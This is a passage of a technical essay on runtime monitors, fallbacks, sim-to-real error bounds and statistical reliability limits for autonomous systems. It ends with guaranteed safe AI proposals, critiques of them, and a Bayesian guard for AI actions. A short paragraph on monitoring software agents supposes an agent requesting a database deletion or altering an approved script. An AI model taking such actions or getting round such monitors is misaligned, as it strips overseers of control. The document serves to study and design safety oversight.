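A monitor also helps if it can raise the alarm earlier. The car could brake briefly while the obstacle is still 100 m away. If its speed falls by 0.6 m/s in one period, it can use the 36.0 m rule. If its speed falls by only 0.4 m/s, it switches to the 53.0 m rule with plenty of room left. The proof must then also assume that the rest of the road to the obstacle is no more slippery than the stretch where the car tested its brakes. That is easier to believe than "the brakes deliver 6 m/s² everywhere", but a single puddle could make it false.

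### When the measurements are slightly wrong

Because real sensors have errors, the exact condition x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ would fail almost every time. Mitsch and Platzer therefore check whether the model allows some true value close to the previous reading to lead to some true value close to the current one. The safety proof must also change, because the controller now has to choose actions that are safe for every true value consistent with the reading, just as the car has to allow for the error of its distance sensor.

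The tolerance makes the monitor less sensitive. Suppose the car's speed sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s in either direction. The drop in speed calculated from two readings can then be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s, so a measured drop of 0.4 m/s could be a true drop of 0.6 m/s. If the readings fall by 0.4 m/s in every period on the wet road, a monitor that compares only successive readings would never raise the alarm.

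The solution is to carry forward the range of true values that the earlier readings allow:

| Time since braking started | Reading | Speeds the reading allows | Speeds the model predicts | Speeds that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.2 m/s | 20.1 to 20.3 | – | 20.1 to 20.3 |
| 0.1 s | 19.8 m/s | 19.7 to 19.9 | 19.5 to 19.7 | 19.7 |
| 0.2 s | 19.4 m/s | 19.3 to 19.5 | 19.1 | None |

The alarm sounds after 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s, and the car travels about 2 m further in the meantime.

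Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the same problem with an aircraft that must avoid another flying at constant speed. The other aircraft's true speed is 0.5 in the model's units, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.1. When the speed began to drift, a monitor that compared only successive readings accepted two steps of drift and raised the alarm only when one reading differed from the last by more than 0.2.

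They also measured how often monitors gave the right verdict in simulations with random disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors were right at every step. The table shows the results with sensor error.

| Simulated system | Steps without an alarm in which silence was correct | Steps needing no alarm in which the monitor stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 100% | 81% |
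| Train control | 100% | 98% |
| Water tank | 94% | 93% |

The aircraft result comes from only five runs of 15 steps, and the others from 100 runs of 50 steps. In the tank, 6% of the steps with no alarm still contained a deviation. This need not contradict the safety theorem, because the controller keeps a margin for deviations that sensor error can hide. But it means the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the model is exactly right than that the system is still safe. The theorem also assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds its stated limit, which the monitor can't always check.

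### Carrying the monitor to machine code

A monitor is also a program, so a compiler can mistranslate it and rounding can change its results. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, describe a chain of tools that starts with a verified model and ends with verified machine code. The resulting program repeats a loop:

1. Ask a separate, unverified controller for a decision.
2. Check the decision with the controller monitor, and replace it with the fallback if it fails.
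3. Carry out the decision and take new measurements.
4. Check whether the measurements fit the model of the physics. If they don't, report a violation and leave the loop.

The program represents each real number by two 32-bit integers, one below it and one above. A comparison can therefore be true, false or unknown, and the program treats "unknown" as a failed check. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the program for ARM or x64 processors.

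The final theorem is that the physical system is in a safe state as long as the program has not reported a violation. It assumes that the sensors and motors work as specified and that the program doesn't run out of memory. The trusted computing base also includes about 12,000 lines of code in the cores of two proof assistants, definitions that the researchers translated by hand from one to the other, and an arithmetic solver. Something also has to prevent the unverified controller from overwriting the monitor's memory.

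Bohrer and colleagues tested the program on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. Its laser sensor measures distance to within 3 cm, and a control cycle takes about 0.2 s. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it under two controllers, one correct and one designed to speed up near the obstacle. With the faulty controller, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

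When the researchers moved the obstacle towards the robot, the check on the physics failed because the model assumes that the obstacle stands still. The theorem's guarantee no longer applies after such a failure. The program then hands control to unverified code, which can't always prevent a collision, because something can still drive into a stopped robot.

The researchers report that the monitors did not raise excessive false alarms, although they give no rate. One reason is that the physics check is lenient. It requires only that the robot still has enough room to drive until the next decision, even if it isn't exactly where the model predicts. For the car, the corresponding check would be d ≥ v²/12, which raised the alarm more than two seconds late in the earlier comparison. The lenient check suits a slow robot that stops almost instantly, but the car needs one that also compares its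 measured braking with the model's.

### Learned controllers inside a verified boundary

VeriPhy's loop treats the unverified controller as a black box, so that controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. The Simplex architecture used this arrangement before ModelPlex, with an experimental controller running the system until a switch hands control to a simple, reliable one. Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. According to Mitsch and Platzer, earlier systems of this kind switched when the controller missed a deadline or broke its specification, but relied on the assumption that the physical system behaved as modelled. ModelPlex also checks that assumption.

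Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, needs this protection most, because the program has to try actions whose effects it doesn't yet know. Shielding lets it choose only among actions that a monitor permits. If a learning program driving the car tries to accelerate when the car is moving at 20 m/s with 30 m to go, the shield makes the car brake instead. The program can still experiment with smoother or faster driving where the rule allows it. If the model is right, the car is safe both during and after training.

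In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) describes work with Nathan Fulton that uses ModelPlex monitors as such a boundary. When no model describes the situation well, a later version steers the system back towards situations where one applies.

A shield protects the car from the learning program's mistakes but not from mistakes the engineer made in the shield's model. Mitsch and Platzer criticise shields whose models use separate states and steps, such as squares on a grid, because these models ignore continuous motion. With 10 m squares and the rule "never enter an occupied square", a shield would let the car drive at 20 m/s into the square next to the obstacle, although the car needs 33.3 m to stop even on a dry road. A shield based on the braking proof avoids this mistake but would still let the car accelerate 36.0 m from the obstacle on a wet road,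 because its model contains the wrong value for the brakes.

Perception networks can have monitors too. For the taxiing aircraft, the fallback was to take another picture, which helps only if the problem passes quickly.

AI agents that act through software are easier to monitor in one respect, because many of their actions can wait. If an agent asks to delete a database, a monitor can hold the request until it has checked it, and refusing it leaves the database intact. Checking the logs afterwards can come too late, since no fallback can recall an email or a payment. The monitor also needs a model of what each command does. If it permits a backup script by name, it relies on the assumption that nobody, including the agent, has changed the script since someone approved it.

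### Assumptions that a monitor cannot observe

A monitor can check only the data it receives. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) study this in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* with a program that calculates the length of a journey from GPS data. The program's contract is the implication that if the input has the agreed format, the distance is correct. The monitor adds a second implication, that if the input doesn't have that format, an alarm sounds.

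In the agreed format, each line contains a time, a latitude and a longitude. The researchers considered two versions of the program, one that reads the input number by number and one that reads it line by line. They then considered two changes to the input:

| Change to the input | Program that reads number by number | Program that reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds the altitude to each line | Reads the altitude as the next time; alarms follow quickly | Ignores the altitude; the result is correct |
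| The line breaks disappear | Doesn't need them; the result is correct | Reads only the first point; the result is wrong and no alarm sounds |

The monitor misses the last case because it works inside the program and receives only the numbers that the input library passes on. The one point that gets through has a valid time and position. Ending the data with the number of points could let the monitor detect that some are missing. Sokolsky and colleagues can verify before deployment that correct input never causes an alarm, but they can't guarantee that every harmful change will cause one.

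Violations of other assumptions can't be detected until it is too late, if at all. The car can't measure how well it would brake on the road ahead until it brakes there. A monitor that compares registers and memory with the model would miss a Spectre attack. Monitoring against a wrong specification also doesn't reveal the error. For example, a monitor derived from "never hit the obstacle" raises no alarm when the car blocks a railway crossing.

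### False alarms and shared faults

The car's monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the car brakes hard for no reason about every 17 minutes, and a lorry close behind may not be able to stop. Drivers would probably switch such a system off. The fallback can therefore be a hazard itself, so it needs a safety argument that covers unnecessary use.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two failed checks in a row. If sensor errors in successive readings are independent, the rate falls to one false alarm per 100 million pairs of checks, or about one every 2,800 hours. But a bump in the road may disturb several readings, so the real improvement could be much smaller. Waiting for the second check also adds 0.1 s, so in the wet-road example a second braking system would have to bring the total deceleration to about 6.3 m/s² instead of 6.2. Engineers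 have to include any such delay when they calculate whether the fallback is still safe.

Faults that affect the monitor and the system together are harder to handle. Suppose the car measures its speed from the rotation of its wheels. If the wheels lock on a wet road, the sensor reports a rapid drop in speed while the car keeps sliding. The controller and the monitor both receive the false reading, so neither reacts. The distance to the obstacle would reveal the problem, because it shrinks faster than the reported speed implies. A monitor should therefore use at least one measurement whose errors have different causes from errors in the controller's measurements.

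The same applies to the computer. If the monitor runs on the controller's processor and the processor freezes, no alarm sounds, and the car keeps following the last command. A separate timer can guard against this by applying the brakes whenever it hasn't received a signal from the processor for, say, 0.2 s. But if one engineer wrote 6 m/s² into the controller, the monitor and the calculation behind the fallback, extra hardware won't protect against an error in that figure.

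After an alarm, the car is guaranteed to be safe only if the worse model is right, the fallback works, and the alarm came while there was still room to stop. How much these conditions matter in practice depends on how often the car has to rely on them, which can't be determined from the monitor's theorem. The monitor's log can help because it records each alarm and the braking that each passed check was based on.

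## Measuring how often assumptions fail

An engineer with a proof can estimate the risk of a crash without waiting for crashes. The theorem rules out a crash on every run where all its assumptions hold, so any run that ends in a crash must be one in which some assumption failed. It follows that

chance of an unsafe run ≤ chance that at least one assumption fails.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for systems that steer by camera. If such a system leaves the set of states the proof allows, the error in the camera's estimates must have exceeded its assumed bound at that moment or earlier.

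Failed assumptions are much easier to study than crashes, because engineers can test brakes hundreds of times on an empty track without hurting anyone. The resulting bound on crashes may be far too high, since weak brakes cause a crash only when something is in the way. It may also be too low if the list of assumptions is incomplete.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose engineers make 300 full-braking stops and none has a deceleration below 4 m/s², the lower limit in the wider braking model. If each stop independently has a chance p of being weak, meaning below that limit, the chance of no weak stops in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for p = 1%. So if the true rate were 1% or more, at least 95% of such test series would contain a weak stop.

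In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

For large n the limit is close to 3/n, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many tests. The same formula applies to trace validation, where each recorded run counts as one test.

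The 95% means that engineers who always use this formula will get a correct limit in at least 95% of their test series. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this car's rate is below 1%. The engineers also have to count the failures. If one of the 300 stops is weak, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and they need 473 stops in total, with no other failure, to get back to 1%. If they instead restart the count after every weak stop, they will eventually get 300 good ones in a row however bad the brakes are.

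The limit also applies per stop. If 1% of stops are weak and a journey includes 50 full stops, the chance that at least one is weak is 39%. To make a claim about journeys, engineers should either use whole journeys as trials or aim for a much lower rate per stop.

### Rates that testing cannot reach

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a typical requirement for aircraft control systems, a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so observing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

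Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the program kept improving at the same pace, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Taking a vote among several separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem either, because calculating their combined failure rate requires assuming that they fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm this at such low rates.

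The exception is a slow system that engineers can test quickly, which does not describe real-time controllers. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is only 16 days.

A refinement proof covers every input to the program, so those inputs need no failure rate, but the physical assumptions still do. Showing that fewer than one stop in a billion is weak would take three billion stops. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each recorded 300 full stops could support a limit of one weak stop in a million, if those stops resemble future ones. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

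### Letting the data set the bound

The brake tests checked a limit that the engineers had fixed in advance. For a camera, they may not know what limit to assume and want the data to supply one. Conformal prediction does this in three steps:

1. Collect n measurements of the error, called the calibration set.
2. Choose the acceptable failure chance α, for instance 5%.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound.

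With 99 measurements and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. A new measurement is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the bound. This is also why, in the earlier calculation, a new stop has a 1 in 21 chance of being weaker than all 20 others.

The method assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed or how the camera works. It requires only that the n + 1 measurements be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent measurements under unchanging conditions meet this requirement. Repeated stops violate it if the brakes wear down, because the latest stop is the most likely to be the weakest. Successive video frames also violate it, since a glare that spoils one frame probably spoils the next. Researchers therefore often treat a whole run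 as a single measurement and record only its largest error.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 60 measured errors, the 95% bound is the 58th smallest. About one calibration set in 20 will give a bound that covers fewer than 90% of new errors, and the engineers can't tell whether theirs is one of them. If they want 95% confidence that their own bound covers at least 95% of new errors, they can use the largest of the 60. The formula for failure-free trials then gives an upper limit of 4.9% on the chance that a new error exceeds it.

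### Simulated robots and real ones

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, used the largest observed error to bound the difference between a simulator and real hardware. They compared a very simple simulated model of a robot that drives forward and turns with wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and with a four-legged robot.

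For each measurement, they sent the robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and recorded how far its position and heading after one time step differed from the model's prediction. The largest of 600 differences for the wheeled robots was 0.198. The formula for failure-free trials then gives 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of such steps have a smaller difference. For the four-legged robot, with 100 measurements, the figure was 97%.

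They then added random disturbances up to this size to the simulator and looked for controllers that avoided obstacles in at least 99% of simulated runs, again at 95% confidence. They tried at least ten candidates for each robot, which weakens the 95% confidence for the same reason that restarting the count of brake tests does. However, 20,000 further simulated runs with the chosen controllers agreed with the result. On the real hardware, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 runs and the four-legged robot in all 10.

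The hardware runs alone rule out only failure rates above 7.2% and 26%. Any stronger claim has to rely on the simulator, and the link is weaker than the percentages suggest. The 99.5% applies to one step of 0.033 s, but a simulated run could last 200 steps. If each step has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound, the chance of exceeding it at least once in 200 steps could be as high as 100%. The simulated disturbances were also independent from step to step, so they tended to cancel out, whereas a real robot with a worn wheel may drift left at every step. The measurements also used random commands, but a controller doesn't choose its commands at random, so its steps may not resemble the measured ones.

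*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer*, a 2026 paper on stochastic simulation-gap functions, handles unmeasured states differently. Its bound on the gap varies with the robot's state and command. Extending that bound to the whole state space requires a limit on how quickly the gap can change between measured points.

### Replacing a controller that is too complex to verify

The gap can also be between the controller that was verified and the one that runs. A neural network that steers directly from camera images has thousands of inputs, too many for current tools to verify it together with the physics. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to imitate such a controller using only the system's exact state, such as its position and speed. They verified the small networks, measured how far the system's path under them diverged from its path under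 the original controller, and enlarged the verified sets by a 95% conformal bound on that divergence. This is the method of keeping a simple model and enlarging the unsafe set by δ, except that δ comes from data.

The method was tested on three standard simulated tasks. In one, mountain car, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth in a valley to climb out. The starting states were divided into regions, and 60 runs were sampled in each. The table compares the results of bounding the paths, using several small networks per task, with those of applying conformal prediction directly to the original controller.

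| Task | Safe cells certified, statistics alone | Safe cells certified, proof and statistics | "Safe" verdicts that were wrong, proof and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 66% | 79% | 0.15% |
| Mountain car | 47% | 72% | 2.1% |
| Cart with a pole | 67% | 75% | 0.00% |

The error rates are below the permitted 5%, and adding the proof let the researchers certify more of the safe starting states. But they counted a cell (a small range of starting states) as truly safe if ten simulated runs from it succeeded, and ten successes don't rule out a failure rate of several per cent. The 95% refers to a run from a random starting point, so a certified region can still contain unsafe starting points.

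Another option is to keep the camera's network and bound only its error. A single bound for all situations has to cover the worst case, which makes the proof much too conservative elsewhere. In a mountain-car experiment with blurred images, Waite and colleagues therefore divided the track into regions with separate bounds. With M regions, they allowed each bound at most an α/M chance of failing, so the chance that any of them fails during a run is at most α.

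The experiment used 4,000 simulated runs, with 500 for choosing the regions, 1,500 for setting the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With one bound for the whole track, the range of positions that the proof allowed was 0.94 at its widest, on a track 1.8 units long. With seven regions, it was 0.115. An earlier method, which varied the bound with time instead of position, gave 0.225. Using seven regions took about five times as much computing time as the time-based method.

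Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extended this to a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. They also measured how often the bounds failed in 2,000 test runs for each system, against a target of 5%. The rates were 3.9–5.3% for the mountain car, depending on how they divided the track, and 2.3–3.4% for the racing car. A rate of 5.3% is within chance variation for 2,000 runs, so the bounds performed as the theory predicts. But the calibration runs for the mountain car had the same blur as the test runs, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen if the blur got worse after deployment.

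### When the calibration data come from somewhere else

Spacecraft that approach other spacecraft face this problem. Almost no labelled pictures of a given target in orbit exist, so engineers train and calibrate the vision system on computer-generated images. The SPEED+ benchmark measures the consequences with about 60,000 such images and 9,500 real photographs of a mock-up, some taken in diffuse light and some under a lamp that imitates harsh sunlight.

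Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, calibrated a simple system so that its stated error range contained the true orientation in 90% of computer-generated images. On real photographs, the range contained it in only 21–38% of images in diffuse light and 9–15% under a sun lamp, and nothing in the output revealed the change. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, found that their system's set of plausible positions and orientations excluded the true one on up to 43.5% of real images.

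Chenni and colleagues reduced this to at most 3.3% by using a neural network to make the calibration images look like real photographs. The network doesn't change the spacecraft's position in the picture, so the original labels remain correct. The change restored the promised coverage for targets of 90% or lower. But the network had to learn from unlabelled photographs taken under the same lamps, and no theorem guarantees that the altered images are close enough to the real ones.

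Robust conformal prediction has a theorem behind it, provided that someone can state how much the data in use may differ from the calibration data. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) uses it with simulator data to calculate reachable sets that remain valid for the real system if the shift is no larger than a stated amount. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies it to monitors that predict whether a robot will violate its requirements.

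These papers measure the shift with an f-divergence, a type of formula for how much two probability distributions differ. The easiest to interpret is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. If 3% of the car's real stops are on ice, which the tests never included, and the rest are like the tests, the total variation is at most 3%. The shift can then lower coverage by at most three percentage points, so the engineers calibrate to cover 98% of test stops in order to cover 95% of real ones.

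The smallest calibration set that can give a bound grows from 19 stops with no shift to 49 with a shift of 3% and 999 with a shift of 4.9%. With a shift of 5% or more, no amount of test data is enough. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) describes this restriction in general form, as a limit on the possible combinations of shift, failure chance and sample size.

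The method therefore suits small shifts. In Dolgov's experiment, coverage under the sun lamp fell from 90% to at most 15%, so the total variation was at least 75 percentage points, while a 90% target can tolerate less than 10. Someone also has to justify the size of the shift. The 2024 survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* suggests estimating it from data, but the data must come from the deployment, and the spacecraft engineers lacked such data.

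A few real trials can also correct an estimate based on many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with prediction-powered inference. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulations. Engineers also run 100 real trials and simulate the same 100 situations. The results match in 92 cases, and in the other 8 the simulated robot succeeds but the real one fails. The estimate for the real robot is 90% − 8% = 82%. Its standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for 100 real trials alone. The simulations improve precision only if they can predict the outcomes of individual real trials.

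*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) reports that a related method made guaranteed intervals about 52% narrower on average than those of nine earlier methods. With a biased simulator, the average reduction was only 23% and varied widely. The recorded robot trials had no matching simulations, so the researchers combined them with artificial simulator results. This makes the benefit of using real simulators less certain.

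### Markov models with uncertain probabilities

Sometimes the event that matters is a combination of smaller ones, such as three lost messages in a row. A Markov model describes a system as a set of states and gives a probability for each move between them, where the next move depends only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of reaching a bad state. The analysis of the taxiing aircraft used this method, with the frequencies of the camera's errors as the probabilities.

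Frequencies estimated from a sample are uncertain, and calculations that use them can magnify the uncertainty. Suppose the car receives warnings by radio, and each sender makes up to three attempts. In a test, 50 of 1,000 messages were lost. At that 5% rate, the chance that all three attempts fail is 0.05³, or 1.25 in 10,000. But the standard 95% interval for the loss rate runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%. At the upper end, the chance is 2.8 in 10,000, more than twice the first figure.

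An interval Markov model keeps the whole range for each probability, and the model checker looks for the worst combination. Here it uses the upper limit for every attempt. In larger models, the probabilities of leaving a state must add up to one, so the checker gives the most dangerous moves as much probability as their intervals allow and gives the rest to the safer ones.

The result of 2.8 in 10,000 also holds only if losses are independent. Suppose the 50 losses came in ten bursts of five, perhaps each time the car drove under a bridge. A run of three lost messages can start at three places in each burst, so at 30 places in the log. A warning first sent at a random moment then has about a 3% chance of being lost on all three attempts, more than 100 times the supposed worst case. The loss rate is still 5%, so no interval around it would reveal the problem.

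The order of the losses shows that they are not independent. If they were, only two or three of the 50 would be followed immediately by another loss, but in this log 40 are. The engineers can add a state to the model for "the last message was lost" and estimate the loss rate separately for that state. The rate is 80% after a loss and about 1% after a success, so the probability of three losses in a row is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%, close to the true figure. The original interval for the loss rate was also too narrow, because the test contained ten independent bursts, not 50 independent losses. If every burst has five losses, the interval should run from about 2.4% to 9.2%.

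### Updating the estimates in operation

The loss rate may also change after the test, so it makes sense to keep updating the estimate. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) designed a method for this and demonstrated it on a simulated underwater robot that cleans the anchor chains of floating wind turbines. Their Markov model uses rates per unit of time instead of probabilities per step.

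For ordinary events, such as a failed attempt to clean a chain, they combine an initial estimate with what the robot observes. If experts expect a rate r and give this estimate as much weight as T minutes of observation, then after n failures in t minutes the new estimate is

(T·r + n)/(T + t).

Suppose the experts expect 0.02 failures a minute, their estimate counts as much as 100 minutes of observation, and the robot has four failures in the next 50 minutes. The estimate rises to (2 + 4)/150 = 0.04. If the experts disagree and give a range from 0.01 to 0.03, the result is an interval from 0.033 to 0.047. The model checker uses the whole interval.

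Before each attempt to clean a chain, the robot checks its possible plans for the remaining chains. A plan is acceptable if the chance of serious damage to the robot or a chain is at most 5% and the battery has enough energy left for the plan's expected use. The robot then picks an acceptable plan that cleans the most chains. At the third chain in the demonstration, all eight plans were acceptable before the first attempt, seven after it failed, and five after the second attempt failed. The third attempt succeeded. By the final chain, the robot had cleaned three chains and skipped one, and another had not needed cleaning.

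Serious damage needs different treatment, because the robot may never have observed any. Zhao and colleagues ask the experts only for rough beliefs. The demonstration used about 88% confidence that the damage rate was below roughly 10⁻⁸ per unit of time, and another 10% that it was between roughly 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The method then calculates the lowest and highest estimates consistent with these beliefs and with the absence of damage so far.

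The upper estimate depends almost entirely on the remaining 2%, which the experts' statements leave open. After 1,000 units of time without damage, the formula gives an upper estimate of about 7 × 10⁻⁶, hundreds of times the rate the experts thought most likely. After 10,000 units, the upper estimate would be about 7 × 10⁻⁷. The robot would need millions of units of time without damage before its record could bring the upper estimate close to 10⁻⁸, so for rare disasters the result depends mainly on what the experts believed at the start.

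## Proofs about world models as evidence that an AI system is safe

The underwater robot checks its plans against a model before each attempt and drops any that are too dangerous according to the model. Some AI safety researchers want a similar check on the most capable AI systems, which could do far more damage. Such an AI could act only if someone had proved either that its actions are safe in a model of the world or that the probability of harm is below some limit.

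Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro published an early version of this idea in 2023. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) summarises their proposal, which starts with simple devices such as sensors, memory chips and processors. Each would come with a proof, based on the laws of physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers would then build larger systems from these devices and use the devices' proofs to prove that the whole system is safe. The suggested products include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area or for a limited time.

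### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of approaches that they call guaranteed safe AI. Each approach has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model, either with a proof or with a bound on the probability of failure. In the braking example, the three parts are the equations of motion, the requirement never to reach the obstacle, and the proof.

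The researchers grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are the levels for the world model:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people wrote |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
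| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A sound abstraction over-approximates the real system. Specifications range from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every situation. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read at level 10.

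A high level for one part does not make up for a low level in another. A level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator is flawless, but the simulator may be wrong. Even level 3 doesn't ensure soundness, since an expert could easily have approved 6 m/s² for the car's brakes. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires over-approximation only "if feasible".

For a model that may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest weakening the conclusion. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then behaviour that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

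(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the AI takes one step per second, the guaranteed probability of safety is 70% after an hour and about 0.02% after a day. The real probability may be much higher, because a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily cause harm, but the proof gives no reason to expect that. The researchers therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down.

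### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson criticised the proposal in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered this and other criticism in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's first objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for bugs in its landing software. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Ammann accepts that no model matches the world perfectly, but replies that a model can be sound without being exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature.

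She gives a similar answer to Dickson's objection that a physical model needs detailed data about the starting state, which nobody has for something like a human body. She says only a model that predicts exact outcomes needs complete data. The braking proof supports her on both points. Because it allows for any deceleration from 4 to 8 m/s², it needs the car's speed and distance but not the temperature of each brake pad. Where engineers can measure the relevant quantities and keep checking them, the methods for widening a model largely answer these two objections.

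Complexity is a harder problem. Dickson argues that the most worrying threats involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. Predicting whether a new virus is dangerous might require simulating years of its effects on a whole body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals of this kind require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

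Ammann replies that proving a virus harmless doesn't require simulating a body. It would be enough to show that no pairing of a protein the virus can make with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus enter a cell. The model would cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because over-approximation usually rules out some acceptable cases.

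This calculation is much smaller, but it is sound only if every route to harm involves one of these pairs. Two viral proteins that open a cell only when they act together could pass the test, and so could DNA that codes for a poison. Engineers found the limits of the car's brakes by testing them on a track, but nobody can deliberately infect hundreds of people to find out what the virus model misses.

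Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the complexity objection more generally. They argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But that doesn't mean anyone could use those models in a proof. The proof has to cover everything the AI might do, while a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works. The AI's predictions may also come from a network that nobody can inspect, which would be a level 1 model.

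For human behaviour, they propose a model that allows each person a set of possible actions, with a proof that covers all of them. This could work for a car, because a pedestrian can move only so fast, but it doesn't work for a chatbot. A reader might do almost anything after reading almost any answer, so the model would rule out every answer. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology. Ammann herself considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots and other problems that depend on what individuals do. She expects it to work best in areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

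She also recommends a monitor with a fallback. A monitor is useful even with a guarantee, because it can check the assumptions the guarantee depends on. Another comment on the essay therefore goes too far in calling monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". A fallback needs time to act, however. A grid operator can often disconnect a faulty controller in time, but nobody can recall a virus after its release.

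Dickson's last objection is that a customer can't tell whether the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication. For software, this works much like checking that an installed file matches the verified binary. For hardware, the customer still has to trust that the chip doing the authentication matches its design.

### Weighing many world models

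When nobody knows which world model is right, an AI's guard can use several. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of models that all fit the data, one of which is right. The highest estimate of danger in the set is at least as high as the right model's estimate, so an action is safe if even the highest estimate is low enough to count as safe.

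To stop far-fetched theories from vetoing everything, the guard gives each theory a probability. This depends on how plausible the theory was at the start (its prior probability) and how well it has predicted the data since. The guard ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guard's estimate is then

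estimated risk = highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts.

If the estimate exceeds a limit C, the guard rejects the action. Suppose the car's guard has three theories about the road:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of a crash if the car accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 70% | 0.1% |
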